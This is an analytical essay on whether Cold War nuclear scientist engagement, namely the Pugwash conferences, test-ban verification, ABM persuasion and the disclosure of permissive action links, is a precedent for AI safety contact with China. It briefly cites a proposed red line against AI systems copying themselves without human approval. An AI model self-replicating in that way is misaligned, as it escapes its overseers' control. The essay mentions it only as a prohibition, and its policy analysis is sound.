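# Cold War and post-Soviet scientist engagement as a precedent for AI safety work in China

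## The comparison and the terms it needs

Scientist engagement is direct, repeated contact between the technical communities of rival states to reduce a danger both face. The best-known examples concern nuclear weapons. From 1957, American and Soviet scientists met at private conferences on the arms race, and in the late 1980s they worked together on measuring nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union broke up, American weapons laboratories signed contracts with their Russian counterparts, and Western governments paid former Soviet weapons researchers whose salaries had stopped. The American laboratories also ran a program with China's nuclear weapons scientists, which collapsed in 1999.

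People who want Western and Chinese researchers to cooperate on the safety of artificial intelligence often cite this record. They argue that scientists from hostile states once lowered the risk of nuclear catastrophe by working together, and that scientists from today's rival states should do the same because AI may bring a catastrophe of similar size. The argument depends largely on how far the earlier contact lowered the risk and on what "working together" means, since the phrase can cover anything from talking over dinner to paying a scientist's salary.

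### Who makes the claim

The most prominent version of the comparison dates from March 2024, when 24 Chinese and Western experts (by the count in *AI Safety in China #13*) signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of scientists' meetings that began in 2023, and its "red lines" are things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes their argument that in the Cold War "international scientific and governmental co-ordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", and that humanity must coordinate again. This careful wording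 credits governments as well as scientists, claims only that their coordination helped, and does not specify which form of coordination was effective.

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, and Fadi Chehadé, a former head of the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, had already drawn a more specific lesson in Project Syndicate in July 2023, when they called for a new Pugwash. The original Pugwash conferences are named after the Nova Scotia village where 22 scientists from ten countries met in 1957 to discuss the nuclear danger. Slaughter and Chehadé proposed a broad institution in which scientists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent would agree on a framework for governing AI. They cite the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize as part of their evidence that the original worked, though a prize honouring the effort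 doesn't show how much effect it had.

Gardels makes the strongest version of the claim in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. He presents the IDAIS meetings as the answer to a danger like the one that led to Pugwash. He calls Pugwash influential in achieving the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, and the third IDAIS meeting took place at its house in Venice.

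Jason Matheny sat on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where, according to Eye on AI (2020), he worked on cooperation with American allies. He has wished for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", something a country would want its rival to have. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. Americans told the Soviet Union about theirs in the early 1960s. The phrase implies a narrower claim than the Beijing statement does, namely that some safety technology exists, or could exist, that makes both sides safer when both have it.

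*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, draws a lesson about timing from the same locks. It argues that experts who already know each other can cooperate when the need becomes urgent, so the United States should start meeting Chinese specialists now, even if the meetings only restate points of agreement. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may by itself be enough to bring strategic rivals into talks.

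These inferences need different evidence. Gardels needs proof that private meetings changed what governments signed. Matheny needs only one clear case in which one state's safety technology made its rival's weapons safer without making them more dangerous. RAND needs evidence that acquaintance came before cooperation and that cooperation depended on it.

### Talk, joint work and pay

The record contains three activities that the general claim tends to merge.

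The first is talk, in which scientists exchange arguments and whatever information their governments do not keep secret. Talk requires few resources and gives away little, but it reduces danger only if somebody with power acts on it. Its effect therefore depends on a chain of people, as when a physicist persuades a colleague, who advises a minister, who changes a negotiating position. Historians can rarely trace every link. The Pugwash conferences are examples of talk, as is the American disclosure about PALs, although that concerned a particular piece of hardware.

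In joint technical work, scientists from both sides handle the same instruments or protect the same materials. They did this when monitoring nuclear tests and again in the lab-to-lab programs, in which the weapons laboratories of two states agree on the cooperation and carry it out themselves, with their governments' permission. Much of that work concerned material protection, control and accounting, meaning the fences, sensors, measurements and records that guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium against theft. The results are easier to check than those of a conference, because scientists can test whether a sensor is running. Joint work also risks revealing more, because people who work side by side pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody can fully write down, and may pass on more than their governments intended.

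Paying the other side's scientists is the oddest of the three. Western governments did it in the 1990s because they feared that unpaid weapons researchers would sell their skills abroad. Payment can work without much trust or friendship, but only if the recipient needs the money.

Evidence for one of these activities is weak evidence for the others. For example, a successful measurement at a test site does not show that conferences change policy, and even if a conference did change policy, that would not be a reason to open a laboratory to visitors.

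Diplomats classify contacts by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments. The AI dialogue that the US and Chinese governments agreed to in September 2026 is Track 1. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) considers it in light of Cold War confidence-building measures, the notices and contacts through which rival armed forces tried to avoid misreading each other. Another frequently cited model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a 24-hour link between governments that grew out of a 1987 US–Soviet agreement. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed 2026) discusses it as a model for a channel on AI incidents. Both the measures and the center are precedents for official communication, so they do not directly support claims about scientists.

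Track 2 dialogues are talks between private individuals from rival states. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, two participants proposed in September 2026 that both states bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and open a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government had endorsed the proposals. Track 2 talks can also continue on a subject after officials have stopped meeting about it. In July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, co-hosted a Track 2 dialogue on nuclear security near Beijing, at a center that the US and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier. According to NTI, strategic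 competition had since derailed the official work.

Track 1.5 falls between the two, with officials taking part in a private capacity. The boundaries between the tracks are not sharp. Chinese government officials attended the Beijing meeting of March 2024, and Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* described their presence as a sign of tacit support. Outsiders often have to guess at a government's attitude from such signs. The tracks also do not correspond to the three activities, because in a lab-to-lab program state employees do technical work with official permission, which is neither a negotiation nor a private talk.

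### Frontier models and who builds them in China

The AI danger discussed here comes mainly from frontier models. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses the term for highly capable foundation models whose abilities could severely endanger public safety. A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on enormous amounts of text, code and images and then adapts to many uses, from answering questions to writing software. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

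Companies build most of China's frontier models, with Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu among the leaders. State-backed laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also train large models. The Beijing Academy was the local partner for the 2024 meeting, according to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). "Chinese AI developers" here means the companies and state-backed laboratories that train the country's most capable general-purpose models. This mix differs from the nuclear cases, in which almost everyone with sensitive knowledge worked for the state.

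### Six questions to ask of a precedent

Whether a past case supports contact with Chinese AI developers depends on why the earlier contact worked or failed. Six conditions vary from case to case.

1. *Did both sides fear the same danger?* Greminger treats this as the condition that may suffice by itself. Two states can use the same word for different fears, however. One may worry about theft or accident while the other worries mostly about falling behind.

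2. *Did each want something that the other could give?* The exchange need not be equal or in kind. One side may offer money and receive access, or offer knowledge and receive reassurance. Where only one side wants anything, the program depends on the patience of the other.

3. *Did both governments permit the contact?* Permission ranges from a signed agreement to a visa that nobody refused. Scientists in a closed state can seldom travel or speak without it, and in an open one they can lose funding, clearances or careers for acting against it.

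4. *Could the scientists separate the useful knowledge from the secret knowledge?* One can explain why a weapon needs a lock without explaining the weapon. AI may be less obliging. RAND gives the example of a test that measures how well a model helps with cyberattacks: a developer could also use it to train the model to attack better. That is capability spillover, help with safety that also makes the recipient's AI systems more powerful. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz summarizes, found in the nuclear cases that the more complex a safety technology was, the more hands-on cooperation and trust its transfer required, because each side risked exposing sensitive information along the way.

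5. *Did the same people meet repeatedly?* Tacit knowledge passes slowly, and so does the ability to tell when a counterpart is being evasive. Brookings' *From Geneva* features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. A single summit with a new delegation offers none of that.

6. *Did political support at home survive a scandal?* Contact with a rival's weapons scientists always leaves its sponsors open to the charge of helping the enemy. A program may do well on the other five counts and still end within months of such an accusation.

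The third and sixth questions overlap, but the third concerns the start of a program, when an official must approve it. The sixth arises later, when that official may have left and a successor has to defend the program before a hostile legislature.

### How the analogy can fail

Hatz reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI and collects the standard objections to the comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons have only military uses. AI is also software, which inspectors cannot count or weigh as they can plutonium. Private industry leads its development, it changes fast, and no event like Hiroshima has produced wide agreement about its risk.

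Hatz thinks the comparison has value despite these differences. She finds that most authors use it in ways the differences do not undermine. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what not to repeat, or cite the radical 1940s plans for international control as proof that governments can seriously discuss radical plans. This is a fair defence of the literature, but it covers only part of the claim about scientists. The claim that a method worked before and will work again assumes a direct transfer, which requires the old conditions, or substitutes for them, to be present in the new setting.

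Some of the objections matter less here than they do for treaties. The difficulty of inspecting software would be a much bigger problem for an agency charged with catching cheats than for two groups of researchers comparing test methods. Speed matters a good deal, because nuclear scientists could build relationships over decades while the weapons changed slowly, whereas a frontier model can be out of date within a year. AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which bears directly on the first of the six questions. The role of companies complicates the second and third, because a firm may want things that its government does not, and the firm's consent cannot replace the state's.

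Hatz notes two weaknesses in the evidence that authors in the field have raised themselves: history offers no direct counterfactuals, and a lesson from nuclear weapons is a lesson from a single technology. Six episodes of scientist engagement are better evidence than one, but they are not independent, because the same American laboratories appear in several of them and the thaw between Washington and Moscow in the late 1980s helped more than one at once.

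People also remember scientist engagement selectively. Gardels credits Pugwash with five agreements and lists no disappointments. Conferences that achieved little leave little to cite. Selective memory can also make engagement look worse than it was, since one spectacular collapse, such as that of the US–Chinese program in 1999, may weigh more in Washington than years of uneventful cooperation.

Participants wrote much of the history. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who took part in these exchanges, published one such account, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). These accounts are indispensable because many official papers remain closed and only participants know what happened in the meetings. But people who gave years to a program have a strong motive to believe it mattered, and colleagues who thought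 it had little value seldom write memoirs about it.

The hardest problem is that nobody can observe the Cold War without Pugwash, or Russia's nuclear stores in the 1990s without American help. Governments that tolerated the contacts may already have been looking for a way to reduce the danger, in which case the meetings were a result of the thaw, not its cause. A treaty that follows a conference is therefore weak evidence that the conference had an effect. The evidence is much stronger when we can trace how a person brought one side information it lacked and a decision changed after it arrived.

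## The Pugwash conferences

Pugwash consisted almost entirely of talk, which makes it the hardest of the historical cases to judge.

### From a manifesto to a village in Nova Scotia

On 9 July 1955 in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out what became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a statement that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), the introduction to a volume of archival studies, reports that eleven eminent scientists signed it, nine of them Nobel laureates. They were reacting to the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had first tested in 1952. They warned that fallout from tests was already endangering people, asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

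Arranging the meeting took two years. The organizers first planned to hold it in India, but they had no money. According to McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference*, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born American industrialist, then offered to pay if they came to Pugwash, his birthplace. Twenty-two scientists arrived in July 1957. Four had flown from Moscow, and Anne Eaton, Cyrus's hostess and future wife, described in a letter to her father how tired they looked after the 18-hour journey (*Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference*). Russell did not attend but sent a recorded message, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*.

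### Who came, who paid and what they could repeat

In December 1957 five people formed a Continuing Committee to run further conferences. They were Russell, the British-based physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. The committee chose every participant, often on a colleague's recommendation, and attending one year did not guarantee an invitation the next. Rotblat, as Secretary General from 1959 to 1973, held much of the power.

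A typical conference lasted three to five days in a good hotel. Participants read each other's papers beforehand, then argued about them under the Chatham House rule, which let them use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The committee set aside small rooms for private conversations and arranged concerts, picnics and walks to encourage more of them. Rotblat said that the participants came "representing nobody but ourselves". Kraft and Sachse call this idea a myth, but one the project needed. Participants constantly took their own government's side, especially during crises, but the belief that scientists could put nationality aside gave them a reason to come back.

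Eaton paid for the earliest conferences. From 1958 the committee encouraged scientists to form national groups, which each paid it an agreed sum every year, and by 1972 more than thirty countries had one. The American group had particular trouble with funding. Eaton was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and said in public that America should cooperate with him, which embarrassed scientists who were trying to look neutral. According to Sachse's *Patronage Impossible*, the Americans finally stopped taking his money after a news agency reported, on 13 September 1960, a remark he had made about "his" conference and the State Department. Other donors, however, were already wary of anything connected with Pugwash.

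In the West, ideas reached governments through personal contacts. Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders in London and Washington, so they depended on better-connected colleagues. This changed after the 1960 Moscow conference, when both governments began to see some use in the meetings and sent their own people. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, took part, as did Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, and Solly Zuckerman, a scientific adviser to the British government.

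The US government wanted to hear what was said at Pugwash without letting scientists negotiate. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred members of the US arms control agency's advisory board from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash (Evangelista, Clavarino et al., *Article Review Forum No. 852*, 2019). Some American participants still kept in close touch with the White House, partly because Soviet scientists took them more seriously if they did.

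### Delegates with instructions

The Soviet Union sent participants through the Academy of Sciences, the state body that ran much of the country's research, and the Communist Party decided who was reliable enough to travel. Party officials briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020) draws on the delegates' instructions, which are in the Academy's archive. The instructions for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in spring 1958, were twelve pages long and covered almost every direction the discussion might take. The delegates were to press for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to tests, and to remind everyone of Sputnik, the satellite whose launch a few months earlier had shown the reach of Soviet rockets. For the third conference, at Kitzbühel in Austria that September, they were told to condemn the American and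 British military intervention in the Middle East and to advertise Soviet science.

This limited the talks, because a Soviet delegate could not concede a point at the table and Western scientists could not tell whether he believed what he was saying. At Kitzbühel, Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet delegation, read out a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev. Some Western scientists complained openly, taking it as proof that Soviet scientists merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev reported to the Academy that his delegation had persuaded the critics by presenting the telegram as evidence that scientists influenced the government. He had good reason to report this, since it made his delegation look effective to Moscow.

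This control also gave Western scientists a reason to attend. A delegate the Party trusted enough to send abroad could also get officials to listen when he returned, and his instructions showed which subjects his government was willing to discuss. Kraft and Sachse describe the connection as a way to observe the Kremlin and possibly to reach it. The Western leaders of Pugwash knew Moscow wanted to use them and accepted this in exchange for access.

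Lüscher found one case in which an idea raised at a conference can be shown to have reached the Soviet leadership. At Lac Beauport the physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the first atomic bomb, suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev took the suggestion home and won over Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb program, and the minister responsible for it. In a June 1958 memorandum to Khrushchev, the three men wrote that the world, like the atom, had split in two, and asked for more scientific exchange. On 17 June the Party's highest body approved the plan and told them to prepare the papers.

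This episode is among the best documented in the history of Pugwash. We know who had the idea, who carried it, who read it and on what day they agreed. However, they agreed only to have another conversation, which didn't take place in 1958. The plan was revived in 1960 with more success.

### Sealed boxes for a test ban

Advocates of Pugwash often connect it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The connection is the technical problem of identifying underground nuclear tests. Underground nuclear explosions shake the ground much as small earthquakes do, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell the two apart from a distance. The American government therefore wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor, but Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

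Unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", offered a partial way round this. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by atomic scientists after the war, explained the plan in its newsletter in March 1963. Technicians would install sealed recording instruments in a country's earthquake-prone areas, and an international body or the other side would supervise the equipment and data collection. If a station had recorded an ordinary earthquake, there would be less reason to send an inspector. A government would also find it harder to hide a test, because the instruments would be much closer to the explosion.

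Pugwash participants trace the proposal to their tenth conference, held in London in September 1962, where American and Soviet scientists jointly recommended such stations. The proposal had become Soviet policy by December. On 19 December a British member of parliament asked about a Soviet offer to place three such stations, called black boxes, on Soviet territory and give international staff access to them. The minister replied, in Hansard's *HC Deb 19 December 1962 vol 669 c183W* (1962), that the stations could help detect events and, if well sited, identify some of them, but that some inspections would still be necessary because the stations could not identify every event.

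The claim for Pugwash rests mainly on the offer coming three months after the conference. The parliamentary exchange confirms the offer but doesn't mention a conference, and the timing has other possible explanations. The Cuban missile crisis came between the two, in October, and gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to seek an agreement. They also had another private channel through the American editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between them from that month until August 1963.

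The American government did not need Pugwash to make it reconsider inspection either. In the summer of 1962, before the London conference, Time reported that Pentagon research had made it much easier than expected to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. Kennedy called 16 senior officials together to consider a change of policy. One option was to replace internationally staffed listening posts with stations run by each country's own technicians, as the Soviet government had demanded.

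Whatever its origin, the offer didn't settle the dispute, which came down to the number of inspections. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that the Soviet government had accepted three inspections a year in January, a figure it had already proposed between 1959 and 1961. The Americans had come down from ten or twelve to seven and would go no further. In February a British member of parliament suggested trading nine or ten automatic stations for fewer inspections, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Tests*, but neither side took up the idea.

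The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 avoided the problem. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory, and still allowed tests underground. It therefore required no black boxes, and nobody installed any under it. Foreign scientists first set up seismic stations near a Soviet test site in 1986.

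Pugwash thus deserves less credit for the treaty than it usually gets. The scientists may well have supplied the Soviet government with a negotiating offer. The offer was not trivial, because it meant accepting foreign-supervised equipment on Soviet soil, but the treaty did not include it. Some people had doubts about Pugwash at the time. In October 1963, two months after the treaty was signed, the organization's own newsletter listed an item called "Is Pugwash becoming Sterile?" under the heading "How Others See Us" (Pugwash 1963).

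### The argument against missile defense

The claim about missile defense is stronger, because the Soviet side is supposed to have changed its mind about a weapon. In the 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming warheads. Most people, including Soviet officials, at first thought nobody could object to a defense.

American scientists objected that a determined attacker could defeat the system with fairly simple countermeasures, so it would not protect the country that built it. They also argued that the other side would still fear losing its ability to retaliate and would build more missiles. Each new defense would then lead to a larger attacking force, and both countries would spend a great deal to end up in more danger. This conclusion is hard to accept because each government would have to leave its own cities exposed so that its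 rival felt secure enough to stop building missiles.

Von Hippel says in *Arms Control Physics* that American scientists put this case to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit the systems. He says two of those colleagues later helped persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet nuclear fusion research program and had sat on the Continuing Committee since 1963, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. Evangelista and colleagues agree that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of mutual deterrence and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them.

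Much of the persuasion took place in the Soviet–American Disarmament Study group, a smaller body that grew out of Pugwash. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, was its American chairman. The physicist Richard Garwin, who went to Moscow with the group, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that it sometimes met in the headquarters of the Soviet Academy. A small group could return to the same argument with the same people, which a conference of a hundred or more could not easily do.

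A membership list from the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that collects declassified documents, confirms that the group had access to power. Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet side, which included Artsimovich. The Americans included George Rathjens, who worked at a research institute serving the Pentagon, and Kissinger, listed as a White House consultant. In 1969 Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser, and he helped negotiate the treaty. The list is good evidence of a channel between the right people, but it doesn't record what they said or whether their superiors listened.

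Most of the evidence for the conferences' influence comes from participants. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a letter that a committee of Soviet scientists sent to the Federation of American Scientists in the 1980s, after President Reagan had revived the idea of missile defense. The committee recalled that American physicists had been crucial in convincing senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such defenses were futile and would only feed the arms race. This testimony is valuable because it comes from the side that changed its mind, but it is also what one would write to enlist American scientists against Reagan's program. It also covers only the physicists, so we still need evidence of who persuaded the Politburo.

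The official record shows that the Soviet government changed its position on limiting missile defenses between 1967 and 1972. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American request to limit them. Formal arms talks began in November 1969. According to PIR Center (2024), a Russian research organization, the two sides agreed in May 1971 to concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting missile defense, along with some limits on offensive weapons. They signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972.

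The Glassboro summit can be read as evidence for or against the scientists' influence. If Kosygin still believed in missile defense in 1967, the talks of 1964 had not yet changed Soviet policy, which fits an account of slow persuasion. But the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made much the same argument to Kosygin at the summit, so scientists were not Moscow's only source for it. By 1969, the United States had also decided to build its own system, and the Soviet government could have wanted limits simply because it expected the Americans to build a better one. The most defensible conclusion is that the scientists made the argument familiar and respectable in Moscow before the government had a pressing reason to adopt it, which would be a real contribution but a smaller one than causing the treaty.

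### Persuasion, propaganda or company

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues for a larger role. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999) he claims that networks of scientists and physicians who worked across borders changed Soviet security policy, citing documents from the archives of the Academy, the Party and the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. He explains this influence by what he calls the paradox of state strength. In an open society, scientists may criticize the government freely, but they compete with lobbyists, legislators, generals and newspapers, and officials can ignore them. In the Soviet Union hardly anyone could speak freely, but the few people the leaders trusted had direct access to them, so a foreign idea that convinced one of these people could reach the leadership quickly.

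Topchiev's success with Khrushchev in 1958 fits this explanation well. It also shows how much the mechanism depended on luck, since it required a leader willing to listen and a scientist willing to risk some of his standing on a foreigner's suggestion.

In September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, Millionshchikov drafted a report on fifteen years of Soviet work in Pugwash. It is one of the archival documents that Evangelista found most useful. Evangelista and colleagues say it was meant to justify continued government support. Millionshchikov therefore had as much reason as any Western memoirist to credit Pugwash with results, and the recent treaty was the best result he could point to. The report is still informative, because he is unlikely to have expected officials to keep funding something they thought useless.

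In 1961 the Internal Security Subcommittee of the US Senate published a staff analysis of the Pugwash conferences. Evangelista cites it as an example of the charge that Pugwash was a Communist front serving Soviet foreign policy. Soviet hard-liners, by contrast, accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

Lüscher's archival work shows that the American critics were largely right about what Moscow wanted. Weeks after the first conference, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko proposed using the scientists' movement to strengthen the Soviet demand for disarmament. Party officials evidently thought that foreigners would find Soviet policy more convincing if scientists explained it. The Party's Central Committee ordered a press campaign and a mass meeting. On 6 September 1957 more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov said he was happy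 that the government shared their view of atomic weapons.

The propaganda charge explains much less about what the conferences did. Even delegates who spoke under instructions could listen to the other side's arguments, and on missile defense the Americans changed the views that Soviet participants had brought with them. A pure front organization would not have produced that result, and it would have been odd for Kissinger and Wiesner to attend one.

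A less dramatic but more damaging criticism is that Pugwash merely coincided with decisions that governments made for other reasons. This fits the test ban best. In early 1958 the Party was already ordering its delegates to demand an end to tests, so the scientists cannot have given Khrushchev that goal, and the treaty he and Kennedy agreed on did not use the scientists' device. The criticism fits missile defense less well, because the scientists had argued for the reversal in Soviet policy before it happened.

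The archives are unlikely to settle how much influence Pugwash had. Kraft and Sachse point out that its leaders preferred to do business in person or by telephone, since they wanted to protect confidences and knew that intelligence services were interested. The committee's minutes are often little more than a list of topics, and many government papers on nuclear policy remain secret. The confidentiality that made people willing to speak has therefore limited the written record. The missing documents are weak evidence against influence, but they also make claims of influence hard to check. For example, the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Forums and Conferences* claims that insights from the discussions "tend to penetrate quickly" to the officials who make policy. The surviving documents confirm that insights sometimes reached officials, but what officials did with them is usually unknown.

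Kraft and Sachse would rather stop treating influence as the main question, and suggest that the organization's long life may itself be a sign that it was useful. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the organization's own account for the Nobel Foundation, counts more than 275 meetings by September 2002. But longevity is a lenient test of usefulness. A private conference costs a government very little, and officials may tolerate one for decades because they occasionally learn something from it, without ever changing a decision as a result.

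### China's twenty-five-year absence

China took part from the beginning. The theoretical physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended four conferences between 1957 and 1960 with Beijing's approval, according to *Minding the Gap*, a study by the historian Gordon Barrett. The Chinese authorities closely controlled their delegation and expected it to pursue state interests, much as the Soviet authorities did with theirs.

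The arrangement then broke down. China's alliance with the Soviet Union was collapsing by 1960, and Chinese officials increasingly thought that Pugwash served American purposes. The US government did little to discourage that view. In the news report that ended Eaton's relationship with the American group, he had said that the next conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department refused to let Chinese physicists attend. Sachse treats the remark mainly as part of the quarrel with Eaton, who was not a neutral source on American policy.

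The subject of the talks may also have contributed to China's absence. During the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates turned to discussing how their countries could deter each other safely. These discussions had little to offer China, which was building its first bomb and regarded both countries as threats. China tested that bomb in October 1964, while it was absent from Pugwash, and stayed out of the test ban that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed in 1963. Pugwash offered a channel between Washington and Moscow, but no comparable one to Beijing in the years when it might have been most useful.

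For about twenty-five years after 1960, Chinese policy towards Pugwash ranged from ambivalence to open hostility. Barrett finds that the personal networks survived anyway, including the tie between Zhou and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin. Official attitudes eased around the mid-1980s, and Chinese participants returned.

More recent Chinese contacts have included retired military officers. Pugwash's *Pan Zhenqiang* (2013) profiles a former major general who once directed a strategic studies institute in Beijing. In October 2024 the British group heard from Zhou Bo, a retired colonel who had worked on arms control. Williams (2024) reports in *A Chinese Perspective on the Path to Nuclear Disarmament* that Zhou spoke mostly about China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and accepted that the nuclear powers would not cut their arsenals while they were competing and modernizing.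 Speakers like these can explain their government's position with authority, but hearing from them is not the same as engaging its weapons designers.

The gap in Chinese attendance is the clearest evidence in the Pugwash record that Chinese scientists needed government permission to take part. Zhou Peiyuan and his foreign colleagues stayed friends for a quarter of a century without that permission, but their friendships were not enough to bring a Chinese delegation to the conferences.

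## Telling the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons, 1961–1963

At the 1963 Pugwash conference, Soviet scientists heard about the permissive action link, an American lock for nuclear weapons. The US government wanted Moscow to know about the device, and Americans had been spreading word of it through other channels since 1961. Of all the precedents, this is the clearest case of a state trying to make its rival's weapons safer.

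### What the lock did

The lock came out of a worry that allied forces might use American nuclear weapons without American orders. In 1960 a congressional inspection team toured bases in Europe where allied forces held these weapons. On one runway it found an aircraft ready to take off, with armed nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot took off without American orders, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the tour, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

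In January 1961 the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories proposed a better lock, a small decoder buried deep inside the weapon and connected by cable to a socket on the outside. The decoder would hold open the circuits that arm the weapon, so that no current could pass. When a crew sent the right code through the socket, the decoder would close the circuits and the crew could arm the weapon. To bypass the decoder, a thief would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together.

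The first electromechanical PALs took a four-digit number, which the crew entered with a portable device. Someone trying one of the 10,000 possible codes every ten seconds would get through them all in little more than a day, so an early PAL mainly gave the owner time to recover the weapon. Later models limited the number of wrong guesses. PALs guard only against people, and separate devices keep a weapon from going off in a fire or a plane crash.

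In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. He acted on a memorandum from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser and a Pugwash veteran. The armed services had resisted, fearing that a lock might jam or a code fail to arrive in wartime. They were persuaded partly because locked weapons could be spread across more bases without Washington losing control of them, which would make it harder for an enemy to destroy or capture them all at once.

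### Why Moscow should have one

Locks on American nuclear weapons protect the United States against unauthorized use by its own officers and allies, but not against a Soviet officer who launches a weapon at Americans without orders.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made this danger hard to ignore. Some American weapons had PALs by then, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Khrushchev had the same problem in Cuba. His troops there had short-range nuclear weapons, as Americans learned only decades later, and Moscow had to rely on officers thousands of miles away not to use them.

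Washington also wanted to reassure Soviet leaders, who complained constantly that West Germans might get control of American bombs. News of the locks addressed that complaint and also gave Soviet engineers an idea to copy. The two purposes are difficult to separate in the record, because an official who cared only about reassurance would have spread the same news.

The Americans used public and private routes. Pentagon officials helped journalists publish articles about the locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 1963 the subject came up at the Pugwash conference and again at a meeting with Soviet officials in Chicago.

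The Americans needed no treaty or Soviet consent to tell the Soviet Union about the locks, and they asked for nothing in return. Soviet embassy staff could read about the locks in newspapers.

### What Moscow did with the news

The disclosure succeeded only if the message reached people who could act on it, the Soviet Union then installed locks, and it did so because of the message. The public evidence for all three is weak, especially for the third.

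A letter in the State Department's historical series suggests that the message may not have reached the top Soviet leaders. Llewellyn Thompson's *Letter From the Ambassador at Large (Thompson)* is addressed to McNaughton as an assistant secretary of defense, a post he took up in 1964, so it came after the speech, the articles and the meetings. Thompson wrote that the secretary of state wanted to consider offering the Russians an exchange of information on how each side controlled its nuclear weapons, though Thompson doubted that they would agree. Thompson, who had been ambassador in Moscow and knew Khrushchev well, dismissed much of the Soviet complaint about allied bases as propaganda but thought it possible that the top Soviet leaders did not fully know how extensive the American controls were. If they did not, two years of publicity had informed Soviet specialists at best.

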